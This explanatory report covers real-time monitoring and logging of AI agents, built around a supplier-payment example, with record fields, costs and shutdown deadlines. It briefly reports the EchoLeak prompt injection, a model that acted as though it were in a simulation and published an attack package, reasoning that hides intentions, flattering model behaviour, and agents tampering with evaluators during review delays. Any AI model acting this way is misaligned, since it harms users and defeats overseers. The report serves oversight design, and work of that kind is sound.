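# Real-time monitoring and logging of deployed AI agents: how quickly records should reach an overseer

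## The records an AI agent leaves and the people who might read them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. Each step can leave a record, or log, which is a stored, time-stamped account of what the agent received, decided and did. Monitoring an agent means getting these records to an overseer, a person or body responsible for watching the agent and able to act on the records or have others do so. How quickly the records should reach an overseer is unsettled, as is whether anyone outside the company that runs the agent should receive them.

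Records of what agents do have become more important because agents increasingly change things instead of just looking them up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for agents to find and use outside software. Tools that let an agent act, rather than perceive or reason, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software work accounts for 90% of usage, but financial transactions are a fast-growing area where the stakes may be high. The study tracked downloads and could not tell whether agents ever called the tools, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

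### One payment, followed through

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Four organisations are involved in each payment. The developer trained the model the agent runs on. The deployer, here the manufacturer, puts the agent to work. A tool operator runs the payments platform the agent calls, and a bank moves the money. One company can have several of these roles. For example, a developer that uses its own agents in-house is also their deployer.

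Firms already sell and test arrangements of this kind. Tipalti, which makes accounts-payable software, has announced an agent that handles invoices from capture to reconciliation, and a connection that lets outside AI products such as Claude Enterprise access its payments data. Visa is running a pilot with the billing firms BILL and Billtrust. Smith reports in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* that agents in the pilot start and complete invoice payments without a person authenticating them. According to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*, the pilot is already processing real transactions.

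Suppose the manufacturer receives an emailed invoice for parts it did order, with a note that the supplier has moved to a new bank. The agent pays the invoice.

| Step | Record it can leave | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: a finance officer tells the agent to pay approved invoices when they fall due | The wording, the officer's identity, the accounts and limits open to the agent | Deployer; the developer's servers also receive the wording when the agent calls the model |
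| Context: the agent fetches the email, the purchase order and the supplier's ledger entry | Copies of the documents, or pointers to them, with times | Deployer; developer, for whatever goes into the model |
| Reasoning: the model compares the documents and settles on paying the new account | The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts | Developer, if it hosts the model; deployer, as far as the developer passes the text on |
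| Tool call: the agent sends a payment order to the platform | Payee, account, amount, the agent's credentials | Deployer, developer and tool operator |
| Bank reply: the bank carries out the order and returns a reference | The order, the time, the result | Bank and tool operator; deployer, once the reply comes back |

The sequence follows the general pattern for agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In that pattern, an agent takes in instructions, gathers context, processes it, perhaps acts, and returns a response. The draft's diagram shows that the agent may go back to the model several times, so the records of a real payment would repeat the middle rows.

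The bank has a valid order from an authorised customer, and nothing in the order shows that the account number came from an email. The payments platform can't see this either. The developer's servers have handled the email and the reasoning, but they receive the outcome only if the agent feeds the bank's reply back into the model. The manufacturer is best placed to see what happened. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever runs an agent can generally see all its outputs, while a tool provider sees only what touches its own service. The paper also notes that those who can see this information may not keep it. When it was written, some cloud providers were already selling language models on no-logging terms, and Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. The table therefore lists records that could exist, some of which may be gone when someone needs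 them.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a payment standard for agents, shows how records held by different parties might be combined after a dispute. It uses two signed documents called mandates, one proving that an agent may buy certain goods and the other proving that it may pay for them. The merchant can produce the first and the payment processor the second. Only the purchasing agent is listed as a source for both, and the protocol treats that agent as a potential attacker, so it relies on signatures that make tampering evident. The protocol does not cover how long to keep the mandates, how to retrieve them, or how the agent works out what the user wants. A complete set of mandates could therefore establish that the manufacturer's agent had permission to pay without showing why it trusted the new account number.

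### How soon, and to whom

Several people might read these records: the manufacturer's finance staff, a security team at the developer, the bank's fraud desk, a regulator, or an outside evaluator. Most of them work for a company with a stake in the agent. An overseer is independent if neither the developer nor the deployer controls it or can dismiss it at will.

How quickly records arrive and who reads them are separate questions, though talk of "real-time oversight" tends to conflate them. If the manufacturer's own finance desk watches every payment as it happens, oversight is fast but entirely internal. An outside auditor who reads the year's payment files the following spring is independent but too late to stop a payment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, lists who should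 monitor and when to monitor as separate open questions. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common, a concern that sending records faster to the same internal team would not address.

Telemetry means records sent elsewhere while the agent is still running. A black-box recorder, named after the device in aircraft, is a protected device or store that keeps records locally for someone to read after an accident. Neither term implies a particular reader. Telemetry can go to the deployer's own server, and an accident investigator independent of the deployer can open a black box.

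Live monitoring doesn't require a stored record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone archiving the conversation. Customers who worry about confidentiality may prefer that nothing is saved, but the deployer will then have little to give an investigator later.

### Five ways of delivering a record

The slowest arrangement is to keep the records and produce them on request. The manufacturer stores everything, and when the real supplier complains that its invoice is still unpaid, an auditor asks for the file. A black-box recorder works this way. Of the five arrangements, this one exposes the least information, because the holder can demand a good reason before releasing anything. Chan and colleagues suggest that an outside adjudicator could approve requests for records that identify particular users. The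 weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to suspect a problem before asking for the records.

Records can also go out on a schedule, for example every night. The overseer then needs no prior suspicion, but sees what happened between deliveries only after it is over. AI companies' monitoring of the agents they use internally has the same limitation. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes separate AI models, called monitors, that read transcripts of agents' completed actions and flag suspicious ones for human reviewers. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about this practice, and it asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether offline monitoring takes minutes or weeks to detect an attack.

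Under triggered transmission, an agent's system sends detailed records only when a preset sign of trouble appears. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, on an agent from the procurement software firm Coupa, suggests that people may end up handling only exceptions, such as a sudden change in a supplier's bank details, an unusually large invoice or a first-time payee. Those exceptions could serve as triggers in an accounts department. A trigger for changed bank details would catch the manufacturer's bad invoice, but it would miss a fraudster who had altered the ledger entry beforehand, since the invoice and the ledger would then agree. Triggers save a good deal of money and attention, but they catch only the kinds of trouble that somebody anticipated.

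Continuous streaming sends every record as the step occurs, which gives an overseer a chance to notice a pattern that no preset rule describes. It does not guarantee that anyone reads the stream, or reads it in time to help. If the record of the tool call and the payment order leave the manufacturer at the same moment, the bank may have moved the money before the overseer has finished reading the record.

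The last arrangement removes that race by holding the action until a check has passed. PYMNTS distinguishes preparing a payment from having the authority to send it. An agent can validate the invoice, confirm the approvals and put the payment in the right batch without being able to release the money. Tipalti lets its customers choose which activities need human approval. In AP2, the provider of the payment credential must use deterministic code, with no language model involved, to verify the mandate before handing the credential over. Every payment then has to wait for its check, and the check can catch problems only in the details it compares. A rule that the payee must be an approved supplier would not stop the bad invoice unless it also covered the account number.

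A deployer can combine these approaches. The manufacturer might hold payments to first-time payees for approval, stream records of its other payments to its finance desk, and keep the whole file for its auditors.

### Three uses, three speeds

The right mix depends on what the record is for. To prevent harm, a record has to reach someone who can intervene while the harm is still avoidable. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions as irreversible actions, along with deleting data and sending communications, and calls for automated monitors that can halt an agent or escalate to a person. Such a record needs little detail, since a payee, an account number and a mismatch with the ledger are enough to justify holding a payment. However, Chan and colleagues observe that live monitoring only finds problems that a person or program can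 recognise immediately, and they think it works best for clear rules, such as those on forbidden actions, leaks of sensitive information and spending caps.

Explaining harm afterwards requires almost the opposite. An investigator who wants to know why the agent believed the email needs the email itself, the reasoning, the tool call and the reply, in order and unaltered. How quickly these records arrive matters much less than whether they survive. Chan and colleagues argue that some logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone, because certain harms are delayed or become visible only across many cases. Their example is a hiring agent whose bias shows up after years of decisions. Only saving the record is urgent, because it has to happen before anyone can lose or edit it.

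How soon records are needed to prove compliance depends on the schedule of whoever requires the proof. An auditor checking that the manufacturer's agent stayed within its payment limits can work from a quarterly file, and often from a sample. Legal duties to keep logs mostly concern which records must exist and for how long. Rao and colleagues treat compliance as a category of monitoring separate from security and from whether the system works. NIST (2026), summarising their report, leaves open how monitoring and auditing relate.

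The case for a live feed depends on harm that someone could have stopped by seeing the records in time. Arguments for faster reporting often rely instead on the needs of investigators. If investigators lacked logs after an accident, that is a good reason to keep better logs, but it is a reason to stream them only if they would otherwise have been destroyed.

### Monitoring that people assume and do not yet have

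Much current policy assumes that agents can be monitored in real time. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (July 2026), Srikumar and Nguyen argue that regulators and AI developers now agree on the need for such monitoring, but that the infrastructure is not yet mature enough for the volume and complexity of current deployments. They cite the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which recommends extending monitoring to an agent's chain of thought. In their example, a bank uses agents to take on new clients. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much to be practical, and even if the bank paid for it, the data would be scattered among parties who do not share it. Human reviewers would also have to judge what the monitors flagged, which requires knowledge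 of banking and patience with false alarms.

This is an opinion article and does not survey what companies have in place. NIST's workshops give it some support. They drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and Rao and colleagues concluded that best practices and validated methods were still "nascent" and listed fragmented logging across distributed systems as one of the barriers. But the workshops took place in spring 2025, and the report's line about developers, hosts and providers each having partial information comes from an earlier paper led by Srikumar, so the two sources are not fully independent. The claim is also about scale. A single manufacturer can already buy a payments agent with a full audit trail, if Tipalti's description of its own product is accurate.

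*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which makes them in some respects easier to follow than human agents, even though visibility into them remains limited. Records are fairly plentiful, but systems for combining them across several companies and reading them in time are scarce.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose that companies start by matching the amount of monitoring to the risk of each deployment, while the industry works towards a shared format for agents' records. They cite Anthropic, which cut the computing overhead of its real-time classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on what that check flagged. They answer readers who would rather restrict agents than monitor them by arguing that restrictions work only against failures someone has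 predicted. That is fair, but a company that monitors by risk level also has to predict where the risk lies. The supplier-payment agent is an easy case, because it moves money that may never be recovered. An agent that summarises supplier emails would get light monitoring, although its summary could lead the payment agent to accept a new account number.

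## What the record must contain

A record is complete enough if an investigator or independent overseer could use it to work out what the agent did, on whose authority, and why. This person did not build the agent or see it run, and may not get straight answers from the people who did.

In the manufacturer's misdirected payment, the bank's entry and an AP2 mandate would show where the money went and who allowed it, but not why the agent accepted the emailed account number. Outsiders were also unable to determine why Copilot failed in the case of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, tried to diagnose the flaw from public information and were left with two explanations.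 Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a real request, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. These faults probably need different repairs. To determine which one occurred, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning, and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

### The fields

**Identity.** An agent needs its own identifier, separate from that of the person it works for. If the manufacturer's agent logs in to the payments platform with the finance officer's password, the platform's records will show that the officer paid the invoice. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping anonymised user and session identifiers with the logs. This limits the personal data in the record, but nobody can tell on whose authority the agent acted unless somebody holds the key that links the identifiers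 to names.

**Permissions.** The record should contain what the agent was allowed to do when it acted, since the settings may change before anyone reviews them. It should also show how the agent got its access: with the user's credentials, with the developer's, through an account it created for itself, or with no credentials at all. A list of actions shows only the permissions the agent used. Ezell and colleagues list excessive access as a separate possible cause of incidents, because an attacker can exploit a privilege the task never required.

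The record must identify the model version and configuration, because a product's behavior can change from one week to the next under the same name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it excessively flattering. The company later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause the problem. The following month, a change to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation) led xAI's chatbot to raise an unrelated political topic with users. An investigator who knew only the product's name could not tell conversations before the change from those after it. Ezell and colleagues therefore want every incident report to give the exact model and system version. They also want it to include runtime settings such as the random seed, which investigators need to rerun the incident.

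Configuration includes the scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's prompts and passes along its tool calls. A coding agent may leave a bug in place because it never saw all the error messages in the terminal. This would look like carelessness to an overseer who saw only the model's outputs. Logging each component's inputs and outputs separately would show where the messages were lost.

**Inputs.** The record must contain the agent's instructions and everything it fetched, in the form the agent received them. A link to a web page is a poor substitute because the page can change, and a screenshot of an email may not show text that the sender hid from human readers.

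The record must contain **tool calls, with their parameters and results**. An entry showing that the agent called the payments tool is nearly useless without the account number. Results, including errors and refusals, matter because the agent's next step depends on them. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the tool's state before, during and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They point out that even complete activity logs can miss relevant facts. For example, a browsing agent's snapshots may not show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

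The record must include the agent's chain of thought. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, quotes the company's account of an incident with its Mythos 5 model. The model correctly recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A record of actions alone would contain the publishing command but leave an investigator to guess whether the model had understood the danger, whereas the reasoning rules out simple ignorance.

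The chain of thought is still weaker evidence than a tool call. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide its intentions. An investigator should check the chain of thought against the agent's actions, and the letter's question to Anthropic about evidence beyond transcripts was reasonable.

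**Human approvals.** The record must show who approved the action, when, and what their screen displayed. Suppose the manufacturer's finance officer approved the bad payment after seeing only the supplier's name and the amount. That approval establishes much less than one given on a screen that highlighted the new account. Ezell and colleagues have no separate entry for approvals in their table of information needs, which is odd because so many deployers rely on a person to release risky actions.

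**Time stamps.** Every entry needs a time stamp, and the clocks that produce them need to agree. Suppose a fraudster edits the supplier's ledger entry two seconds before the agent pays, and the agent's clock runs five seconds slow. The combined record will show the edit after the payment, and an investigator could wrongly rule out the edit as the cause.

### From robots to language-model agents

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the machine's internal status, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible.

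Applying this proposal to language-model agents changes what the box must record. A robot's designer can list most of the relevant variables in advance, such as distance readings, motor commands and the controller's current mode, but a language model has no comparably short list of readable internal variables. The closest substitute is the large amount of text in its prompts, fetched documents and chain of thought.

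Ezell and colleagues also draw on accident investigation, including a scheme from aviation that traces causes from organisational practices down to individual errors. They sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, system prompts, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). Then they match each piece of information to the causes it could reveal. User prompts and fetched content mainly help reveal contextual factors, and scaffolding logs mainly help reveal system factors. Within the activity log, reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as time stamps can help reveal all three kinds of cause, so a deployer who needs to save space should drop them last.

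Besides a recorder, they want developers to keep change logs for each model version, covering training data, feedback and learning methods, and in severe cases to give investigators access to the model itself. Incident reports can include redacted logs, while the developer and deployer should by default keep the complete logs and provide them if an investigator asks. This limits exposure, but it also leaves the most useful evidence with the organisations that have the most to lose from it.

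The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The companion report lists auditability as one of ten principles, separate from traceable identity, least privilege, legibility and human oversight. For each principle, it describes technical practices from industry and the governance context in jurisdictions including the US, China, Singapore and the EU. Listing identity separately from auditability is sensible, since even a detailed log doesn't show who acted if it is attached to a shared account. The principles also have broad backing, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But agreement that agents should be auditable does not settle which fields a particular log must have.

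OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI that give common names to the parts of an agent's activity. They cover the agent's name and identifier, the model requested and the model that produced the response, the conversation, and each tool call. Through 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development. They kept sensitive content (instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results) out of the log unless someone turned it on. A deployer could therefore follow the conventions correctly and still have a log without the supplier's email or the account number.

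That default makes sense for the usual purpose of such logs, which is to find slow or broken services without copying customers' data into another system. For the same purpose, engineering teams often keep only a sample of their traces. A 1% sample is enough to show that a payments tool is slow, but it will probably not include a single payment to a fraudster.

The two approaches fit together reasonably well, because Ezell and colleagues specify in detail what to record but leave open the format, which OpenTelemetry supplies. OpenTelemetry omits much of that content by default. To pass the stranger's test, a deployer could use OpenTelemetry's names, turn on the content fields, keep every trace for risky tasks, and add its own fields for permissions and approvals. That would go well beyond the automatic event logging that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

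### Joining records from several agents and firms

Suppose the manufacturer has one agent that summarises supplier emails and another that pays invoices. The payment agent's record contains a statement that the supplier has moved banks, attributed to the summarising agent. The summarising agent's record contains the email but no payment. Even if each record is complete, an overseer would need both to explain the loss.

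Joining log entries requires a shared identifier. In OpenTelemetry, each operation has its own identifier, the identifier of the operation that started it, and an identifier for the whole job, which is called a trace. Software passes the trace identifier along with each request, so an investigator can later collect every entry from the same job and arrange them as a tree. The links between operations also preserve the order of cause and effect when clocks disagree.

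This works well inside one company. Between companies, each recipient has to store the sender's identifier next to its own. The web standard for passing trace identifiers lets a recipient discard the incoming one and start a new trace, which a cautious bank may prefer to do. Unless one side logs both identifiers, the investigator has to match entries by payee, amount and time, which fails if the supplier sent two invoices for the same sum on the same day. Bank payments are easier to trace than most actions because the international message standard ISO 20022 includes a reference that the payer sets and each bank passes on unchanged. If the manufacturer's agent put its trace identifier there, or logged the reference beside it, the investigator could match the bank's entry to the chain of thought with certainty.

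Many other tools have no such field. Bengio and colleagues say that practices around multi-agent systems and agents' supply chains are less settled than the rest and are still being researched. They also consider it a research priority to build infrastructure that identifies and authenticates agents so that others can trace their actions.

### What a full trace costs to keep

Storage is the usual reason for keeping less. To estimate its cost, we assume that the payment agent makes 20 model calls per invoice, each leading to one tool call. The text starts at 10,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text of about four characters) and grows by 2,000 tokens per step with new documents, reasoning and results. Each token takes four bytes, an action-only entry takes one kilobyte, and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month. The records are not compressed or backed up.

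The text reaches 50,000 tokens, or 200 kilobytes, by the end of the job. A simple logging system will store far more, because the agent resends the whole conversation at every step. The 20 requests grow from 10,000 tokens to 48,000 and total 580,000.

| What the manufacturer keeps | Per payment | Per 100,000 payments | Monthly cost of holding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 20 kB | 2 GB | $0.04 |
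| Full trace, each piece of text stored once | 200 kB | 20 GB | $0.40 |
| Full trace, every request stored as sent | 2.3 MB | 232 GB | $4.64 |

A full trace is thus ten times the size of an action-only record if the system avoids duplicates, and more than a hundred times if it doesn't. For an agent that works through a browser, twenty screenshots of 500 kilobytes each would add 10 megabytes per payment, or a terabyte for the 100,000 payments, which would cost $20 a month to store. Commercial logging services charge much more than the price of raw storage to keep data searchable, but even at a hundred times the assumed price, the deduplicated full traces would cost $40 a month.

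The same arithmetic holds for a large developer. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* that Anthropic recently searched about 481 million transcripts for evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. If each transcript were as long as the payment trace, which is only a guess, the collection would take up 96 terabytes and cost about $1,900 a month to store.

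At an assumed $1 per million tokens, having a monitor read all 50,000 tokens of each trace costs $5,000 for 100,000 payments, about a thousand times the price of storing the same text for a year. Srikumar and Nguyen's claim that full logging would be impractically expensive for a bank is more convincing if it includes the cost of reading the logs. A deployer can therefore afford to keep everything and have its monitors read selectively. At least for text, discarding the chain of thought saves too little money to justify losing the evidence.

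Confidentiality is a better reason to keep less, and developers already delete many records sooner because of it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. If the manufacturer's real supplier waits six weeks before chasing its unpaid invoice, a developer that keeps records for 30 days has probably deleted its copy of the reasoning. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the developer can extend once an investigation begins, with longer retention from the start for agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts. In the manufacturer's case, only the longer retention would help, because nobody suspected anything during the first 30 days.

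### When nothing is recorded at all

A well-designed record is no use for activity the logging system never covered. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a large logging gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. The gap was in its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers.

Anthropic runs classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic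 Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator thezvi, gives the same figures from his own reading of the risk report.

The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could look back. It had its Claude Sonnet 5 model screen every message people sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both legitimate and potentially dangerous uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That conclusion is only partly reassuring, because it depends on one model's screening of 133 million exchanges and on people reading 92 transcripts.

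One definite consequence of the gap was that Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the flag was still in place, did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The report rated the risk as "very low", and Anthropic now says the rating should have been "low". Outside readers could not have noticed the error. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere without its knowledge.

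Tying blocking and logging to one switch was a design mistake, because there are good reasons to turn off blocking but keep logging. Testers who try to elicit harmful answers need the model to respond, and their sessions are among those most worth recording. In its own account of monitoring internal use, Anthropic describes asynchronous monitoring separately from blocking interventions.

Even with separate switches, an overseer would still need a way to notice that someone had turned the logging off. A log that contains only alarms is empty both when nothing bad happens and when the alarm is disconnected. The system therefore needs to record when it checks an exchange and finds nothing, or at least count its checks. An overseer can then compare that count with the number of requests the model's servers handled, which the developer has to measure anyway for billing and capacity. In this case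 the comparison would have shown 133 million exchanges and no checks, without anyone reading a conversation. Any change that turns off logging should also create an entry, with a name and an expiry date, in a log that the same setting cannot affect.

Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development activity in one place and use AI to analyse them. It plans to get there before its models can automate much of its research, though thezvi thinks the company is not close. A central log covers only the channels connected to it, so the company would first need a complete list of the places where people and programs can reach its models.

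## How late is too late

People who call for "real-time" monitoring seldom say how many seconds or hours they mean. A deployer can work out its own deadline by comparing the time the whole oversight system takes to stop the agent with the time to harm, which ends when the damage can no longer be undone. Both are measured from the first recordable sign of trouble. The time to harm may be less than a second for one task and more than a month for another, so a single standard would be too slow for some agents and needlessly expensive for others.

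### From action to shutdown

Stopping an agent takes five steps. The system captures a record and sends it to the overseer, a monitor detects that something is wrong, a person decides what to do, and then someone or something shuts the agent down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a similar sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and notes that the stages can overlap. If they don't overlap, their delays add up, and oversight prevents the harm only if

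> capture + sending + detection + decision + shutdown < time to harm

The first two terms make up the reporting delay, which is the only part that a faster feed can shorten.

Computer security has an older version of this condition. The security writer Winn Schwartau expresses it as P > D + R, meaning that a protective device must hold out longer than it takes to detect an attack and respond. In his example of a jewellery robbery, detection and the police response take 121 seconds in total. The robbers succeed if they need less time than that, so a window that withstands three minutes of hammering would stop them.

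Capturing an AI agent's records takes almost no time. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) measured a median of 0.67 milliseconds per step to compute the data its detector uses. Sending the records takes as long as the deployer chooses, from a fraction of a second for a stream to a day for a nightly file.

Detection is harder to speed up, because a monitor may need to see several steps before it can recognise a failure. Sending records sooner does not help if those steps have not happened yet. In one comparison in the same paper, the detector caught 57% of failures when the failing runs continued for a median of eight steps after the trouble began, and 38% when the median was four, at the same rate of false alarms.

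Some monitors also wait until an interaction ends before reviewing it. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes after they end. If an interaction lasts three hours, the monitor might not review a mistake from the first minute until almost three and a half hours later. The 30-minute figure is part of what GovAI wanted companies to publish, but it doesn't include the time staff take to investigate an alert.

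*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses the term "time-to-review-and-patch" for the delay between a monitor flagging a problem and a person stepping in. The agents keep working during this delay. The paper argues that even a couple of hours could have severe consequences inside an AI company, where agents might use the time to influence research or tamper with the systems that evaluate them.

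Shutting an agent down also takes time. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes a monitoring platform with a remote kill switch. Software on the agent's side regularly checks for commands, so the agent can keep running until the next check. Cleaning up takes longer than stopping the agent. *AIR* (2026), which tested an automated incident-response system for agents, found that deciding whether an incident had occurred took a small fraction of the agent's running time, while containing it and restoring the environment typically took about as long as the agent's own work.

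*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends comparing the shortest observed time to harm with alert and stop times measured under a realistic workload, including several runs at once. Comparing averages is not enough for a deployer that wants to prevent harm reliably.

A deployer can calculate the reporting deadline by subtracting the other delays from the time available to reverse an action. Suppose the manufacturer's monitor takes one minute to flag a bad payment, a finance officer takes two hours to decide what to do, and cancelling the payment and stopping the agent takes five minutes. These steps take 126 minutes, so if the bank lets customers cancel a payment within three hours, the record has to arrive within 54 minutes. A file sent every half hour always meets that deadline, but an hourly file sometimes misses it. If the bank allows only two hours, no feed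 is fast enough, and the manufacturer has to speed up its review or hold payments before they go out.

### What each hour of delay costs

The time-to-harm condition gives a yes or no answer, which suits a single disaster. Many agent failures instead cause a small loss with each action until somebody stops the agent. Schwartau proposed measuring the risk to a network as exposure time, meaning how long an intruder has to cause damage unhindered. A deployer can turn exposure time into money:

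> expected loss = actions per hour × expected loss per action × total delay in hours

Suppose the manufacturer's agent makes 60 payments an hour, day and night, averaging $1,000 each. A fraudster starts sending false bank details, and one payment in 50 now goes to the wrong account and cannot be recovered. The expected loss is $20 per payment, or $1,200 an hour. Detection, decision and shutdown still take 126 minutes, except where the table gives a shorter review.

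| Arrangement | Average wait for the record | Total delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily batch | 12 hours | 14 hours 6 minutes | $16,920 |
| Five-minute feed | 2.5 minutes | 2 hours 8.5 minutes | $2,570 |
| Continuous stream | Under a second | 2 hours 6 minutes | $2,520 |
| Five-minute feed with a 15-minute review | 2.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes | $470 |
| Check before payment | None | None | $0, if the check covers the fault |

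The average wait is half the interval between deliveries, because the fraud may start at any point in the interval. In the worst case, a daily batch arrives a full day after the first bad payment, and the expected loss rises to $31,320. The wait is measured from that first payment, so the first $1,000 is also lost under every arrangement except the check.

Replacing the daily batch with a five-minute feed saves $14,350 per incident, and going from that feed to a continuous stream saves another $50. A minute is worth $20 wherever in the chain the manufacturer saves it, so it makes sense to remove the minutes that cost least to remove. Here, most of those are in the finance officer's review. Cutting that review from two hours to 15 minutes saves $2,100, 42 times the gain from continuous streaming.

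A two-hour review also requires somebody to be on duty. If the finance desk closes at six in the evening and opens at eight the next morning, an alert raised at seven waits 13 hours, while the agent loses an expected $15,600. The officer would see a batch delivered just before eight as soon as a live stream. The stream would help at night only if the manufacturer staffed the desk or let the monitor stop payments by itself.

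The figure in the last row is zero only if the fraudster has not altered the supplier ledger to match the invoice. If he has, the check and a monitor that applies the same rule to the live feed will both miss the bad payments, and the losses will continue until a supplier complains. After 30 days they would come to $864,000, however quickly the records reached the overseer.

The formula assumes a steady rate of loss, but losses in a real incident may not be steady. A fraudster who finds that a small invoice works may follow it with a large one. The later minutes of a delay then cost more than the earlier ones, and a quick shutdown is worth more.

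### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspection is the closest worked-out precedent for basing a deadline on how long it would take for harm to occur. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal components of a bomb. It then gives timeliness goals, which are targets for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

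| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The estimates assume a state that already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes, and has built the bomb's non-nuclear parts. They exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The agency may accept longer goals for a state in which it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times, but its corresponding chapter has no separate entry for the three periods. It defines detection time as the estimated time available to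 detect a step on the path to a weapon.

For AI agents, this approach would base the deadline on pessimistic assumptions about what an agent could do with its access, and relax it where other evidence gave reason for confidence. An agent that can release payments would have a shorter deadline than one that can only draft them, just as metal has a shorter conversion time than spent fuel.

The 2001 glossary states that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but in the first row of the table it allows a month to detect the loss of metal that a state could convert in 7–10 days. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, called this puzzling. He checked the conversion estimate against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and calculated that Los Alamos made its last uranium components in nine days or less. If inspectors visited every 30 days and conversion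 took ten, they would arrive before conversion was finished in only a third of diversions that began on random days. A state that knew the schedule could begin the day after a visit and finish before the next one.

Cochran also objects that even detection within the conversion time would leave too little time for the agency's staff to report to its board, for the board to report to the UN Security Council, and for diplomatic pressure to work. The timeliness goals cover detection but not the decision and the response. The same objection applies to any oversight system that measures only how fast it detects trouble. Slides by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC, 2025) conclude that timely detection is not possible for these metals, but this is not an independent assessment because the center commissioned Cochran's estimates.

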